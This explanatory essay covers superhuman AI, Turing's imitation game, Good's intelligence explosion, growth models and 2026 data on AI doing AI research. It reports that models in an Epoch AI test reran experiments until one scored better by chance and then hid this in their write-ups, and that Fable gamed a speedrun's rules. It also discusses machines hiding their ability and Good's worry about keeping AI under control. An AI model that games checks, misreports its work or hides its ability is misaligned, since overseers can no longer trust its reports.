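# Superhuman machine intelligence and the human standard: why exceeding people calls for different assumptions from resembling them

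## Being like a person, matching a person and exceeding a person

Superhuman machine intelligence is a machine's ability to do intellectual work better than the best people. It may cover a single task, as with a chess program, or in principle almost every task. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later built accounts of the future around machines that far exceed people.

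Much thinking about artificial intelligence pictures machines becoming increasingly like people. People ask whether a program can talk like a person, pass a student exam or do somebody's job. The human standard is the habit of judging, predicting or supervising a machine by comparing it with a person. The habit is sensible for machines that resemble people or roughly match them. But it also brings expectations, for example about what a machine will want or whether anyone can check its work, that become doubtful once a machine exceeds everyone.

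A human-like machine works or behaves as people do, however well or badly it performs. A human-level machine performs about as well as people do, by whatever method. A superhuman machine performs better than the best people, though the term means little unless one says at which tasks. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is a system far more capable than people across virtually all of them. Writers often ignore these distinctions. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature treats AGI, superintelligence and ultraintelligence as interchangeable, which makes it hard to say what would follow if any of them arrived.

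### Similarity and ability

"Human-like" and "human-level" are also confused, and this does more damage because the first describes how a system works and the second how well it performs. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, point out that the two are logically independent: a system may reach human level by means quite unlike a person's, and a system with a human-like organisation may perform well below human level. They favour human-like organisation, arguing that a definition of general intelligence that mentions only performance gives researchers no guidance about what to build. Readers who reject that argument still need the distinction.

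The AI and nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall gives a fuller set of terms in *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of the 2007 book *Beyond AI*. Four describe levels of ability. Hypohuman AI is below people, and diahuman AI is crossing the human range. Epihuman AI is just above the most capable individuals but still continuous with them. Hyperhuman AI outperforms the whole scientific community at any task. Two more terms describe character, and Hall says both can apply at any level. Parahuman AI works alongside people and draws on theories of how people function. Allohuman AI differs from people in its senses, its ways of representing the world or its motives.

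The sociable robots that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT were human-like in manner but far below human level. An ant is also far below human level, and it is nothing like a person. A program that copied a particular person's brain and ran at the brain's own pace would be human-like and at about human level. Hall suggests an alien counterpart, an intelligent ant, which would have a capable mind but motives that no person shares.

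His model of an epihuman system, one above the human level, is the ten smartest people the reader knows, without their egos, each copied a hundred times and all working on one project. Such a system is superhuman, but little about it is strange apart from the numbers and the missing egos. A modern chess program is both superhuman and alien, though only at chess, because it searches through far more positions than any player could consider.

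Hall compares the thousand copies to one very bright person with a thousand times as long for every task. He gets the factor of a thousand from Moore's law, the regular growth in computing power for a given price. Ten years after somebody builds a human-level program that learns, he reasons, the same program will run a thousand times faster on hardware of the same cost. It could then take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks. This assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every year. If it doubles every two years, the program will be only 32 times faster after a decade and will take twenty years to become a thousand times faster. The main point, that a mind can be thoroughly human-like and still far exceed any human being, holds at either rate.

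Alienness may matter less for ability than one would expect. Hall holds that human intelligence is universal, in the sense that people can learn to do what evolution did not equip them for. People have no inborn faculty for reading, but with practice they read much faster than they can talk. An experienced accountant uses a calculator almost as if it were part of the hand. Hall therefore expects the main differences between people and allohuman AI to lie in motives and in the style and volume of communication.

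Hall also expects the contrast between parahuman and allohuman to fade as systems advance, since a very capable system can acquire whatever knowledge of people it needs. A human manner then becomes a skill that a system can have whatever its motives are, as in Hall's example of an advertising program that wins a customer's trust without deserving it. A machine's outward likeness to people is therefore good evidence about what is inside it only while that likeness is hard to produce.

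### Turing's imitation game

The clearest model of gradual human-likeness predates this terminology and comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950). In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague to discuss, with a game. The first version has three players: a man, a woman and an interrogator. The interrogator sits in another room, exchanges typed messages with the other two, and has to say which is the man and which is the woman. The man tries to cause a mistake and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would decide wrongly as often if a machine took the man's part. Later in the paper, a man takes the woman's part, and the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

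In Turing's imitation game, typed messages hide the machine's voice and appearance. Turing saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and no reason to penalise it for its looks. But intellectual differences still count against the machine. An answer beyond any person's ability gives it away just as surely as one too foolish for any person to give. The best possible result in the game is to pass for a person, and a machine with superhuman skill can do that only by concealing the skill.

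In Turing's specimen dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764. The witness pauses for about 30 seconds and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721, so the answer is exactly 100 too low. The tens column adds up to 12 (5 plus 6 plus the 1 carried from the units), so the hundreds column should be 9 plus 7 plus another carried 1, which makes 17. Forgetting that carry gives the witness's 6, a common mistake when people add long numbers on paper.

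Turing does not remark on the slip or say whether the witness is the machine or the man. Later, he replies to the objection that an interrogator could unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He answers that a machine programmed for the game would not try to give the right answers, but would deliberately introduce mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator. He adds that a mechanical fault would probably show itself in an unsuitable choice of mistake. A dropped carry is suitable because it is a mistake a person might make. The half-minute pause would likewise hide a machine's speed, as would the 15 seconds the witness takes in the same dialogue to find a checkmate that is one move away.

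Turing's treatment of speed shows how the imitation game shapes one's view of a machine. He noted that parts of the computers of his day already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, and he counted this as a margin of safety to cover losses of speed elsewhere. A machine playing the game has no use for any speed left over and can only wait. For Hall, the same factor of a thousand turns a human-level program into an epihuman one.

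Turing knew that the imitation game puts machines at a disadvantage. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because of his slowness and bad arithmetic, and a machine might likewise fail to pass for a man even though it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble anybody if some machine does play the game well. Jack Copeland concludes, in an introduction to the paper, that success in the game is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary, just as breathing unaided is sufficient for being alive but not necessary. A machine may therefore fail because it is less intelligent than a person, or because it is more intelligent and doesn't hide it well.

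Turing also thought that machines might exceed people. In his talk *Can digital computers think?*, broadcast on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, he repeated his forecast that by the end of the century it would be extremely difficult to guess whether typed answers came from a man or from a programmed machine. Later in the talk he said, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do". Even if people could keep such machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought the species would feel greatly humbled. He compared the prospect to being overtaken by the pig or the rat, but said this danger was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. In another BBC talk of about the same time, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, he expected thinking machines to exceed human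 powers before long and at some stage to take control.

Turing held both views but did not say how to get from the first to the second. The imitation game does not help, because the interrogator cannot distinguish a machine that passes with roughly human ability from one that passes by hiding far greater ability.

### The tests of 2025 and 2026

Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questioning. Jones and Bergen, two cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, reported a test close to his design in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each interrogator held two five-minute text conversations side by side, one with a person and one with a program, and then said which was the person. They recruited 126 students and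 158 workers from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants for research, and collected 1,023 games.

The programs were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that uses simple rules to turn a user's words into questions. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa each had two versions, one with instructions to adopt a particular human persona and one without. An interrogator who guessed at random would choose the program half the time.

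| Program | Persona instructions | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | baseline | 23% |
| GPT-4o | baseline | 21% |

Even the versions without a persona fooled interrogators in at least 30 per cent of games, which is enough to meet Turing's forecast. The two versions with a persona also met Jones and Bergen's harder standard, that interrogators should do no better than chance.

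The two GPT-4.5 results came from the same model with the same abilities. Only the instructions differed, and they mostly told it to do less. The Decoder's *GPT-4.5 fooled 73 percent of people into thinking it was human* quotes instructions for a persona that spells badly, types mostly in lower case, speaks bluntly and never uses a full sentence when a word or two will do. The instructions also told the model not to show how much it knew. This extends Turing's dropped carry from arithmetic to a whole personality, and it raised the share of people who took the model for human by 37 percentage points.

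Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, to be the human 73 per cent of the time, probably because it fitted their idea of how a person chats with a stranger better than the actual person did. This doesn't show that GPT-4.5 is more human than people are. Nor does it show that the program is superhuman at impersonation, since its rivals were students and paid volunteers who had presumably never practised convincing anyone that they were human.

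The result does not seem to depend on the five-minute limit or on English. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's account of the research, reports that models passed in 15-minute conversations as well as five-minute ones. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a three-party test in Finnish, but only 36 people completed that experiment, so its numbers deserve less weight than those from San Diego. In the Finnish test, the judge sees both answers at the same moment, so the machine does not need to imitate human delays, such as pausing for 30 seconds over a sum.

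When a model passes the Turing test, it shows that people who meet a stranger online can no longer be confident from a short typed conversation that the stranger is a person. It shows little about the model's ability. Jones and Bergen describe the test as a measure of humanlikeness and say that it does not test intelligence directly. Their baseline results support this, since interrogators took ELIZA for the human at least as often as GPT-4o, even though only GPT-4o can write programs and explain physics. The games GPT-4.5 won also reveal almost nothing about how capable it is, because it had been instructed to seem ignorant.

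There is an older dispute about whether passing Turing's test shows that a machine thinks. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy imagined a machine with a gigantic table that lists a suitable reply to every possible course of conversation. It would pass just by looking up replies. Copeland answers that no such table could actually exist, because real storage and search time are limited, and that Turing offered a practical criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. That seems a fair defence of Turing, but it doesn't address the other half of the objection, which is that two systems can arrive at the same replies in quite different ways. Even a perfect score for human-like behaviour would therefore not show that a machine works in a human-like way.

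### What the human standard lets people assume

The human standard supports seven assumptions, which people seldom state because they seem like common sense. Three of them depend mainly on the machine being like a person. The first is that it wants the kinds of things people want, for reasons they would recognise. The second is that people can predict what it will do, at least roughly, by asking what they would do in its place. The third is that its ability comes from people, who supply the examples and the teaching. Turing proposed building a machine this way, by programming something like a child's mind rather than an adult's and then educating it. All three assumptions can fail even if the machine's ability is not superhuman. The first two would fail for Hall's intelligent ant, even if it were no more intelligent than a person.

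The other four assumptions depend on how capable the machine is. People tend to assume progress will naturally stop at human level, or at least pause long enough for everyone to adjust. They assume they will remain the machine's employers or colleagues, because some work will still need them. They assume they can check what it does, since an expert who could have done a job can usually tell whether someone else has done it well. And they assume they can measure the machine against themselves with exams and contests designed for people.

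Hall gives some reason to doubt that AI would stay at the human level for long. He avoids the phrase "human-equivalent" because machines do not reach the human range in every skill at once. When he wrote, chess programs had already passed it, but programs that read and wrote had not yet reached it. He thought AI would probably pass through the human range, which he calls the diahuman phase, too quickly for cheap human-level robots to upset the economy. His example of a thousand copied experts also casts doubt on the assumption that people can check a machine's work, even when nothing about the machine is alien. Together, the copies could produce a lifetime's work every couple of weeks, and a human supervisor would need years to read it.

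## Good's ultraintelligent machine and the step from human level to beyond

In August 1962 the British computing pioneer B. V. Bowden said on television that a machine only as intelligent as a person would be pointless, because people can already produce human brains more easily "by the usual method". I. J. Good reported this remark in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as a sign that highly intelligent people can overlook the step beyond human level. He agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build one could, at double the cost, build a machine far more intelligent than any person.

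Good gives no calculation for his guess of "double the cost". The guess matters because it is all he offers for the step from the human level to the level above it, and his better-known argument begins only after that step.

### The argument of 1965

Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses any person in every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

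Given Good's definition, the early steps of his argument are hard to deny, but an intelligence explosion requires more. Each new machine must be better at design than the last, and the improvements must not dwindle. The machines must also have the time and materials to build what they design, and they must actually do it. Good discusses only the last of these conditions, citing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He does not think this problem is insurmountable, since the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment.

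The definition also has a gap, because it compares the machine with individuals, however clever, while large groups of people design computers. A machine that outperforms every individual engineer might still be worse at designing computers than a whole industry of engineers. Copying the machine, as with Hall's thousand copied experts, would help close the gap if somebody can afford to run the copies.

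Good infers from the intelligence explosion that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The benefit to people depends on this condition, but the explosion does not, since a disobedient machine could set one off too. The condition is also an odd safeguard, because people would rely on the machine for advice about controlling it.

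Good cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least £100,000 million to the world, and suggested valuing an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, or one "megakeynes". But he was uneasy about the outcome, and added that the value could be positive or negative. The machine would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, but it might also make humanity redundant.

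Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. The failed prediction counts against his estimate of how hard the first machine would be to build, but it is not evidence about what would happen once one existed.

### From a theory of the brain to principles nobody can guess

Most of Good's paper is about the human brain. He believed designers would need to understand more about the brain or human thought before they could build an ultraintelligent machine, and he offered his "subassembly" theory as a start.

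The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a cell assembly, a large group of brain cells that keep one another active for roughly half a second. Good added that when an assembly breaks up, smaller and more tightly connected parts of it, called subassemblies, stay active for longer, typically about ten seconds, and help to determine which assembly becomes active next. His example is the mathematician A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. Each digit turns up many times, so Aitken could not work out the next digit from the current one alone, but the traces of the last six were enough. For example, 415926 leads to 5. Good also thought that a sentence's meaning for a listener lies in the subassemblies it leaves active.

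Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to share much of this organisation. It would contain a very large artificial neural network with millions of units working at once, perhaps connected by tiny radio transmitters. It would handle ordinary language well, so its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. Its training would resemble a child's, with positive and negative reinforcement. So far this is close to Turing's plan for a machine that starts as a child.

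Good claimed a resemblance to people only for the first ultraintelligent machine. Ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" In his argument, human-likeness is a way of getting started. What people learn about the first machine by comparing it with themselves may not apply to the machines it designs or to their successors.

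The neural networks of 2026 fit Good's outline fairly well: they are large, parallel and good with language, and reward plays a part in their training. Their builders did not use the subassembly theory, but Good had allowed for something like this. He supposed that money and complication could substitute for ingenuity, so that a carelessly designed machine of ten trillion components might do as well as a well-designed one of a billion. If so, people may reach human level by a method they do not fully understand, and can then try the same method on a larger scale.

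### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), rebuilt the argument to start at the human level. He uses AI to mean a machine of human-level intelligence, and AI+ to mean a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++ exceeds that person's intelligence by at least as much as the person exceeds a mouse's. His three premises are that there will be AI, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after AI+.

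Chalmers uses "soon" loosely. As the philosopher Jesse Prinz points out, Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each later one. He could therefore be right even if nothing happened that most people would call an explosion.

The second premise is that progress will not stop at human level. Chalmers defends it by asking what method people will have used to make the human-level machine and whether they can extend it. Bowden's "usual method", biological reproduction, makes human-level intelligence, but it differs from engineering in an important way, because parents cannot adjust it to get more intelligence. Machine learning can probably be extended, because engineers who reached human level with it could improve the learning algorithm or continue the training.

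Toby Walsh, a computer scientist quoted in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), objects that this confuses being intelligent at a task with being able to improve one's intelligence at it. The objection seems weak against the step from AI to AI+, where human engineers can do the improving, but it is stronger against the third premise, where the machines have to do it.

For the third premise, Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine can design another that is 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence more than doubles after eight generations and grows more than a hundredfold after fifty. Walsh replies that a machine could improve itself an infinite number of times and still remain below some bound. If the gains are 10 per cent, then 5,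 then 2.5 and so on, no machine is ever more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first.

Chalmers adds the words "absent defeaters" to each premise. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A world war would count as a disaster, Good's example of a machine that fears for its job as disinclination, and an enforced ban on the research as active prevention.

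Chalmers's list of defeaters does not include shrinking gains, and it should not, because a defeater stops a system from using a capacity it has. If the gains shrink, later machines lack the capacity to make large improvements, and the third premise is false. The qualification therefore does not answer Walsh's objection.

### A growth model

The proportionality thesis is about how far each generation gets. It leaves open how long a generation takes, and for the people living through it that may matter more. A simple equation brings out the possibilities:

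dI/dt = c·I^k

Here I is the machine's ability, with the human level set at 1, and t is time in years. The constant c is the rate of improvement at the human level, so if c is 0.1 a year, a human-level machine begins by improving at 10 per cent a year. The exponent k determines how that rate changes as ability grows.

| k | I after 5 years | I after 10 years | Time for first doubling | Time for second doubling |
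|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 2.25 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years |
| 1 | 1.65 | 2.72 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 2.00 | diverges | 5 years | 2.5 years |

With k at 0.5, ability keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With k at 1, growth is exponential. With k at 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Ability then reaches 10 after nine years and 100 after nine years and eleven months, and the equation gives no finite value at year ten.

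No real machine becomes infinitely capable. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of progress beyond the human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this last kind of growth hyperbolic. They note that in finite natural systems, various frictions usually bend such a curve into an S shape long before it diverges. No one knows at what point those frictions begin for AI research.

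Nothing in this equation makes progress pause at the human level. Even the slowest of the three curves passes that level and reaches four times human ability by year twenty. A pause at the human level would need a cause outside the equation. Training that only copies people might cause one, since it has no examples of ability beyond the human level.

The exponent k is higher if more able machines do research faster, and lower if each further improvement takes more work than the last. Suppose that a machine of ability I does research I^a times as fast as one at human level, and that the work needed for the next 1 per cent improvement grows as I^d. Then k equals 1 + a − d. The percentage growth rate rises if a is larger than d and falls if a is smaller.

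In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described the case of k = 2. Suppose human-level programs design computer chips and take two years to double a chip's speed. When they run on the new chips, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings fits into four years. Research speed rises in proportion to ability, so a is 1, and each doubling is no harder than the last, so d is 0. If people did all the design work instead, a would be 0 and the chips would improve at a steady exponential rate.

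k is hard to estimate from early data, because after one year the three curves stand at 1.10, 1.11 and 1.11, and no existing test could separate them. The label "explosion" also covers very different speeds. Ability eventually diverges for any k above 1, but with k at 1.1 that takes a hundred years. After ten years at that k, ability is 2.87, only slightly more than the 2.72 of ordinary exponential growth.

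### Does improvement get harder faster than machines get better?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, replying to Vinge, objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion, which Vinge had taken from Good. Hanson described an engineer who works on making himself 1 per cent smarter. If each gain speeds the engineer up and the next 1 per cent is always equally hard, his intelligence goes to infinity in a finite time. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn the most valuable ideas early, and further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve with practice, but more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly during the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers made chip engineers far more productive for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because the engineers' tasks also grew harder.

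Hanson's examples are good evidence that d is above zero but weaker evidence that d exceeds a. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who has argued with Hanson about this for years, replied in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that past technology was developed by brains that stayed much the same. Chip engineers got better tools, but nobody could use the new chips to speed up or redesign the engineers. Yudkowsky calls the quantity in dispute the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more thinking ability one gets by using thinking ability to make better thinkers.

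Yudkowsky looks to human evolution for evidence. Natural selection kept favouring bigger brains for millions of years, until they were more than three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he infers that the returns on larger brains did not fall off steeply. The inference seems fair for evolution, but the returns there were surviving children, which are only loosely related to returns in chip design or learning algorithms. He does not claim to have settled the matter, and proposes that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical facts would refute it.

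In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that the defences by Chalmers and the philosopher Nick Bostrom do not adequately support it. He reasons, among other things, that good ideas become harder to find, that progress is limited by its slowest essential part, and that large increases in computing power often produce only modest gains in performance.

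In one of the best measurements of the first effect, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the growth model, this supports Thorstad less decisively than it seems to, because the number of transistors on a chip rose roughly a millionfold over the same period. If transistor counts stand in for ability, an 18-fold increase in difficulty over a millionfold improvement makes d about 0.2. Growth would still accelerate if machines a million times better did research more than 18 times as fast. They might not, and transistor counts are a poor proxy for intelligence. Still, the figure shows that ideas can become much harder to find without k falling below 1.

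Most of the disagreement is therefore about a, the extent to which better machines speed up research. Chalmers thinks the effect is large. He notes that the fairly small difference in ability between Turing and an average person comes with an enormous difference in what they can design. The comparison is suggestive, but Turing came to computing when very few people had worked on it and much was still easy to discover.

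Max More, a philosopher and futurist, doubted in 1998 that the effect would be large. He was sure that machines would reach human level and granted that designers could then speed them up. But he argued that a very fast mind of human quality would still have to run experiments, wait for the results and get slower people to cooperate. It would also have no better ideas about intelligence than people. More observed that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to raise themselves to a higher level. He expected a "Surge, not a Singularity", and thought that enormous improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

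His comparison with cognitive scientists is the weaker part of the argument. Such scientists cannot copy themselves, edit their own brains or try out a thousand variants overnight, but a program's designers can do all of this to a program. The point about experiments is harder to answer, because someone who thinks a thousand times faster than a colleague but waits just as long for each training run will not make discoveries a thousand times faster.

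### AI in AI research, 2026

Some data now bear on these arguments, because AI companies use their own systems to develop the next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports how often the company's agents, programs that carry out a task over many steps, succeeded at research tasks that staff gave them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated share that agents completed without help rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

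Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but at 35 per cent of those to launch one and 25 per cent of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved, so some of the rise may come from a different mix of tasks.

The figures suggest that a is above zero, since better models are doing more of the research, but how far above is much less clear. Suppose agents did 46 per cent of all research work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace. Research would then go about 1.85 times as fast, and making the agents quicker at those tasks would add nothing. In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI expected this kind of constraint, with the tasks that are hardest to automate taking up more of the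 researchers' effort and becoming the bottleneck. It named computing power as a further limit. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention.

So k need not be constant. It could stay below 1 while people must do some essential part of the work, and rise above 1 once machines can do that part too. Then slow growth today would be a poor guide to growth after machines take over the last human task, unless computing power or experiments then limit the pace, as More would expect.

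Measures of the results are scarcer than measures of activity. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports one from OpenAI's November study. It uses the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests into one score. Frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index, while Epoch estimates a gain of 14 points a year since late 2024. Meanwhile, the agents' working time rose 11-fold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. The staff still credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, though some who worked on the first stage of training had developed ideas with an agent.

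Agents' work rose 11-fold while the rate of progress rose 17 per cent, which looks like a small effect, but the comparison is rough because the two index figures cover different periods and research done by agents in October had little time to affect any finished model. The index also cannot be used to estimate k until it is known what a point represents. A steady number of points a year is linear growth (k = 0) if each point represents an equal amount of ability, but exponential growth (k = 1) if each represents an equal percentage gain. Computing power also grew, which would raise c regardless of what the agents did.

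In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam takes OpenAI's data as evidence against the fastest forecasts. Between June and October, the length of task that agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than one would expect from *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of explosive progress, or from extrapolations of tests by the evaluation group METR. This counts against forecasts of an explosion very soon, but it does not rule out a later one, because a few months is too short to tell an accelerating curve from a steady one.

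A more direct test is to give an AI system a research problem to solve without human help. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe such an experiment at Epoch AI. They chose a training technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and tested two models that had never seen it, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. Each model got 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access, and had to invent a technique that beat a strong existing baseline.

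Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, or 35 per cent if one ignores how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and they concealed or played down the repetition in their write-ups, so the researchers had to check everything. Newer models, whose training data probably included the human technique, still did not match the original result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly reconstructing the technique.

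This evidence suggests that the loop in Good's argument had not closed by October 2026, because the models could not replace the people who think up new methods. That fits a low value of a for this part of research. But Owen and Bye tested only one problem, and they measured how much particular models can contribute, while the exponent depends on how that contribution changes from one generation of models to the next.

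Other trials suggest that it matters a lot whether a machine can check its own progress. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* bases the conclusion in its title on two case studies. It contrasts open-ended research with narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, on which many evaluations have found agents making progress. Breaking a speed record is one such narrow task. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable tried to beat the record for training a program to recognise the small pictures in a standard collection called CIFAR-10. It cut the time from 1.98 seconds to 1.828, nearly 8 per cent, where two slightly older models had found no improvement. It also gamed the rules in places, and people had to regrade its work.

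Speed records like these are the closest thing here to a measure of k, because each one builds on the last and shows how hard the next gain is. But they cover only a narrow part of research. Epoch AI plans to expand its invention test and repeat it with later models, which would show how quickly the machines' share of the harder part is growing.

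## Vinge's Singularity and what can be known about a superhuman mind

Good admitted that he could not guess what principles ultraintelligent machines would use to design their successors. Vernor Vinge extended this difficulty to the future as a whole, arguing that it becomes hard or impossible for people to foresee once minds greater than the human mind exist. People usually predict what someone will do by asking what they themselves would do in that person's place, and Vinge's claim implies that this method will stop working.

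Vinge first met the problem while writing fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee that experimenters raise to human intelligence. He never wrote the sequel he thought important, about the first person to receive such an improvement. When he tried something similar, the magazine editor John Campbell replied, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A human author can imagine giving a chimpanzee the abilities it lacks because the author has them, but can't know in the same way which abilities humans lack. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, opens with Vinge's account of the episode.

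In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dates his first published comments on the Singularity to January 1983, in *Omni* magazine. Ten years later he presented the full version of the idea at a NASA symposium.

### The essay of 1993

Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, forecast that technology would create beings more intelligent than humans within about thirty years. He called this the Singularity and compared it to the rise of human life on Earth. He argued that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which has to test each variation in the real world. People can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that did this even faster would leave the human past as far behind as people have left the lower animals.

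In mathematics, a singularity is a place where some regularity fails. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that nothing has to become infinite there. His Singularity is therefore different from the curve in the growth model that diverges after ten years, though the name makes the two easy to confuse. A machine could gradually pass the human level and still bring about a Singularity in his sense, if the old ways of predicting stopped working. He still thought a sudden transition, which he called a "hard takeoff", was quite likely. In a hard takeoff, the whole change takes perhaps less than 100 hours and gives no obvious warning.

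The mathematician John von Neumann had used the word "singularity" earlier. His colleague Stan Ulam recalled a conversation in the 1950s about technical progress accelerating until human affairs could no longer continue as people know them. Vinge thought von Neumann meant only "normal progress", in which people go on inventing things, but faster. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence was the essence of the Singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody ever properly absorbs. The difference matters for prediction. People who fall behind human inventors can catch up by studying, because the inventors think as they do, but extra study may not be enough if the inventor is a superhuman mind.

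Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence. Researchers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between a person and a computer might also become so close that the user counts as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the use of computers and networks to extend human ability "intelligence amplification". He thought this was very likely much easier than pure AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. He remarked that even in 1993, somebody with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

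A person who becomes more intelligent by stages might find every stage understandable. Vinge (2010) noted that many enthusiasts find intelligence amplification comforting for this reason. In a September 1998 email debate (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), he had agreed that someone who becomes greater than human would more properly regard the Singularity as a horizon, which recedes as one approaches it. But he doubted that the same person would still exist after so large a change. A child includes everything that was in the four-celled embryo it came from, but nobody would describe the child as the same embryo with a longer view. For people who stay as they are, an amplified human might be as hard to predict as a machine.

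Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because a critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had for thirty years been promising such things "within thirty years". In 2010 he kept the same dates and described the coming creatures as surpassing people in every intellectual and creative dimension. By December 2026, with four years of Vinge's window remaining, AI systems exceeded the best people at some intellectual tasks but not all.

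He also described the signs to expect if no Singularity was coming. Hardware improvements would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further improvements. Computers would be immensely powerful, but nothing would ever wake up. The period would look like a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress.

Five years later, Vinge offered a reason why this might happen, which he named "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of its hardware's power. If hardware a thousand times better than some early machine allows an effectiveness of 3, hardware a million times better allows 6, and reaching 12 requires hardware a trillion times better. Vinge was imagining how analysts in 2050 might explain why the failure had been obvious all along. He did not claim that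 the law was true, and he admitted that he had no way of measuring effectiveness. In his 2005 talk he listed symptoms to look for, including the failure of large software projects and hardware demand that falls behind Moore's Law.

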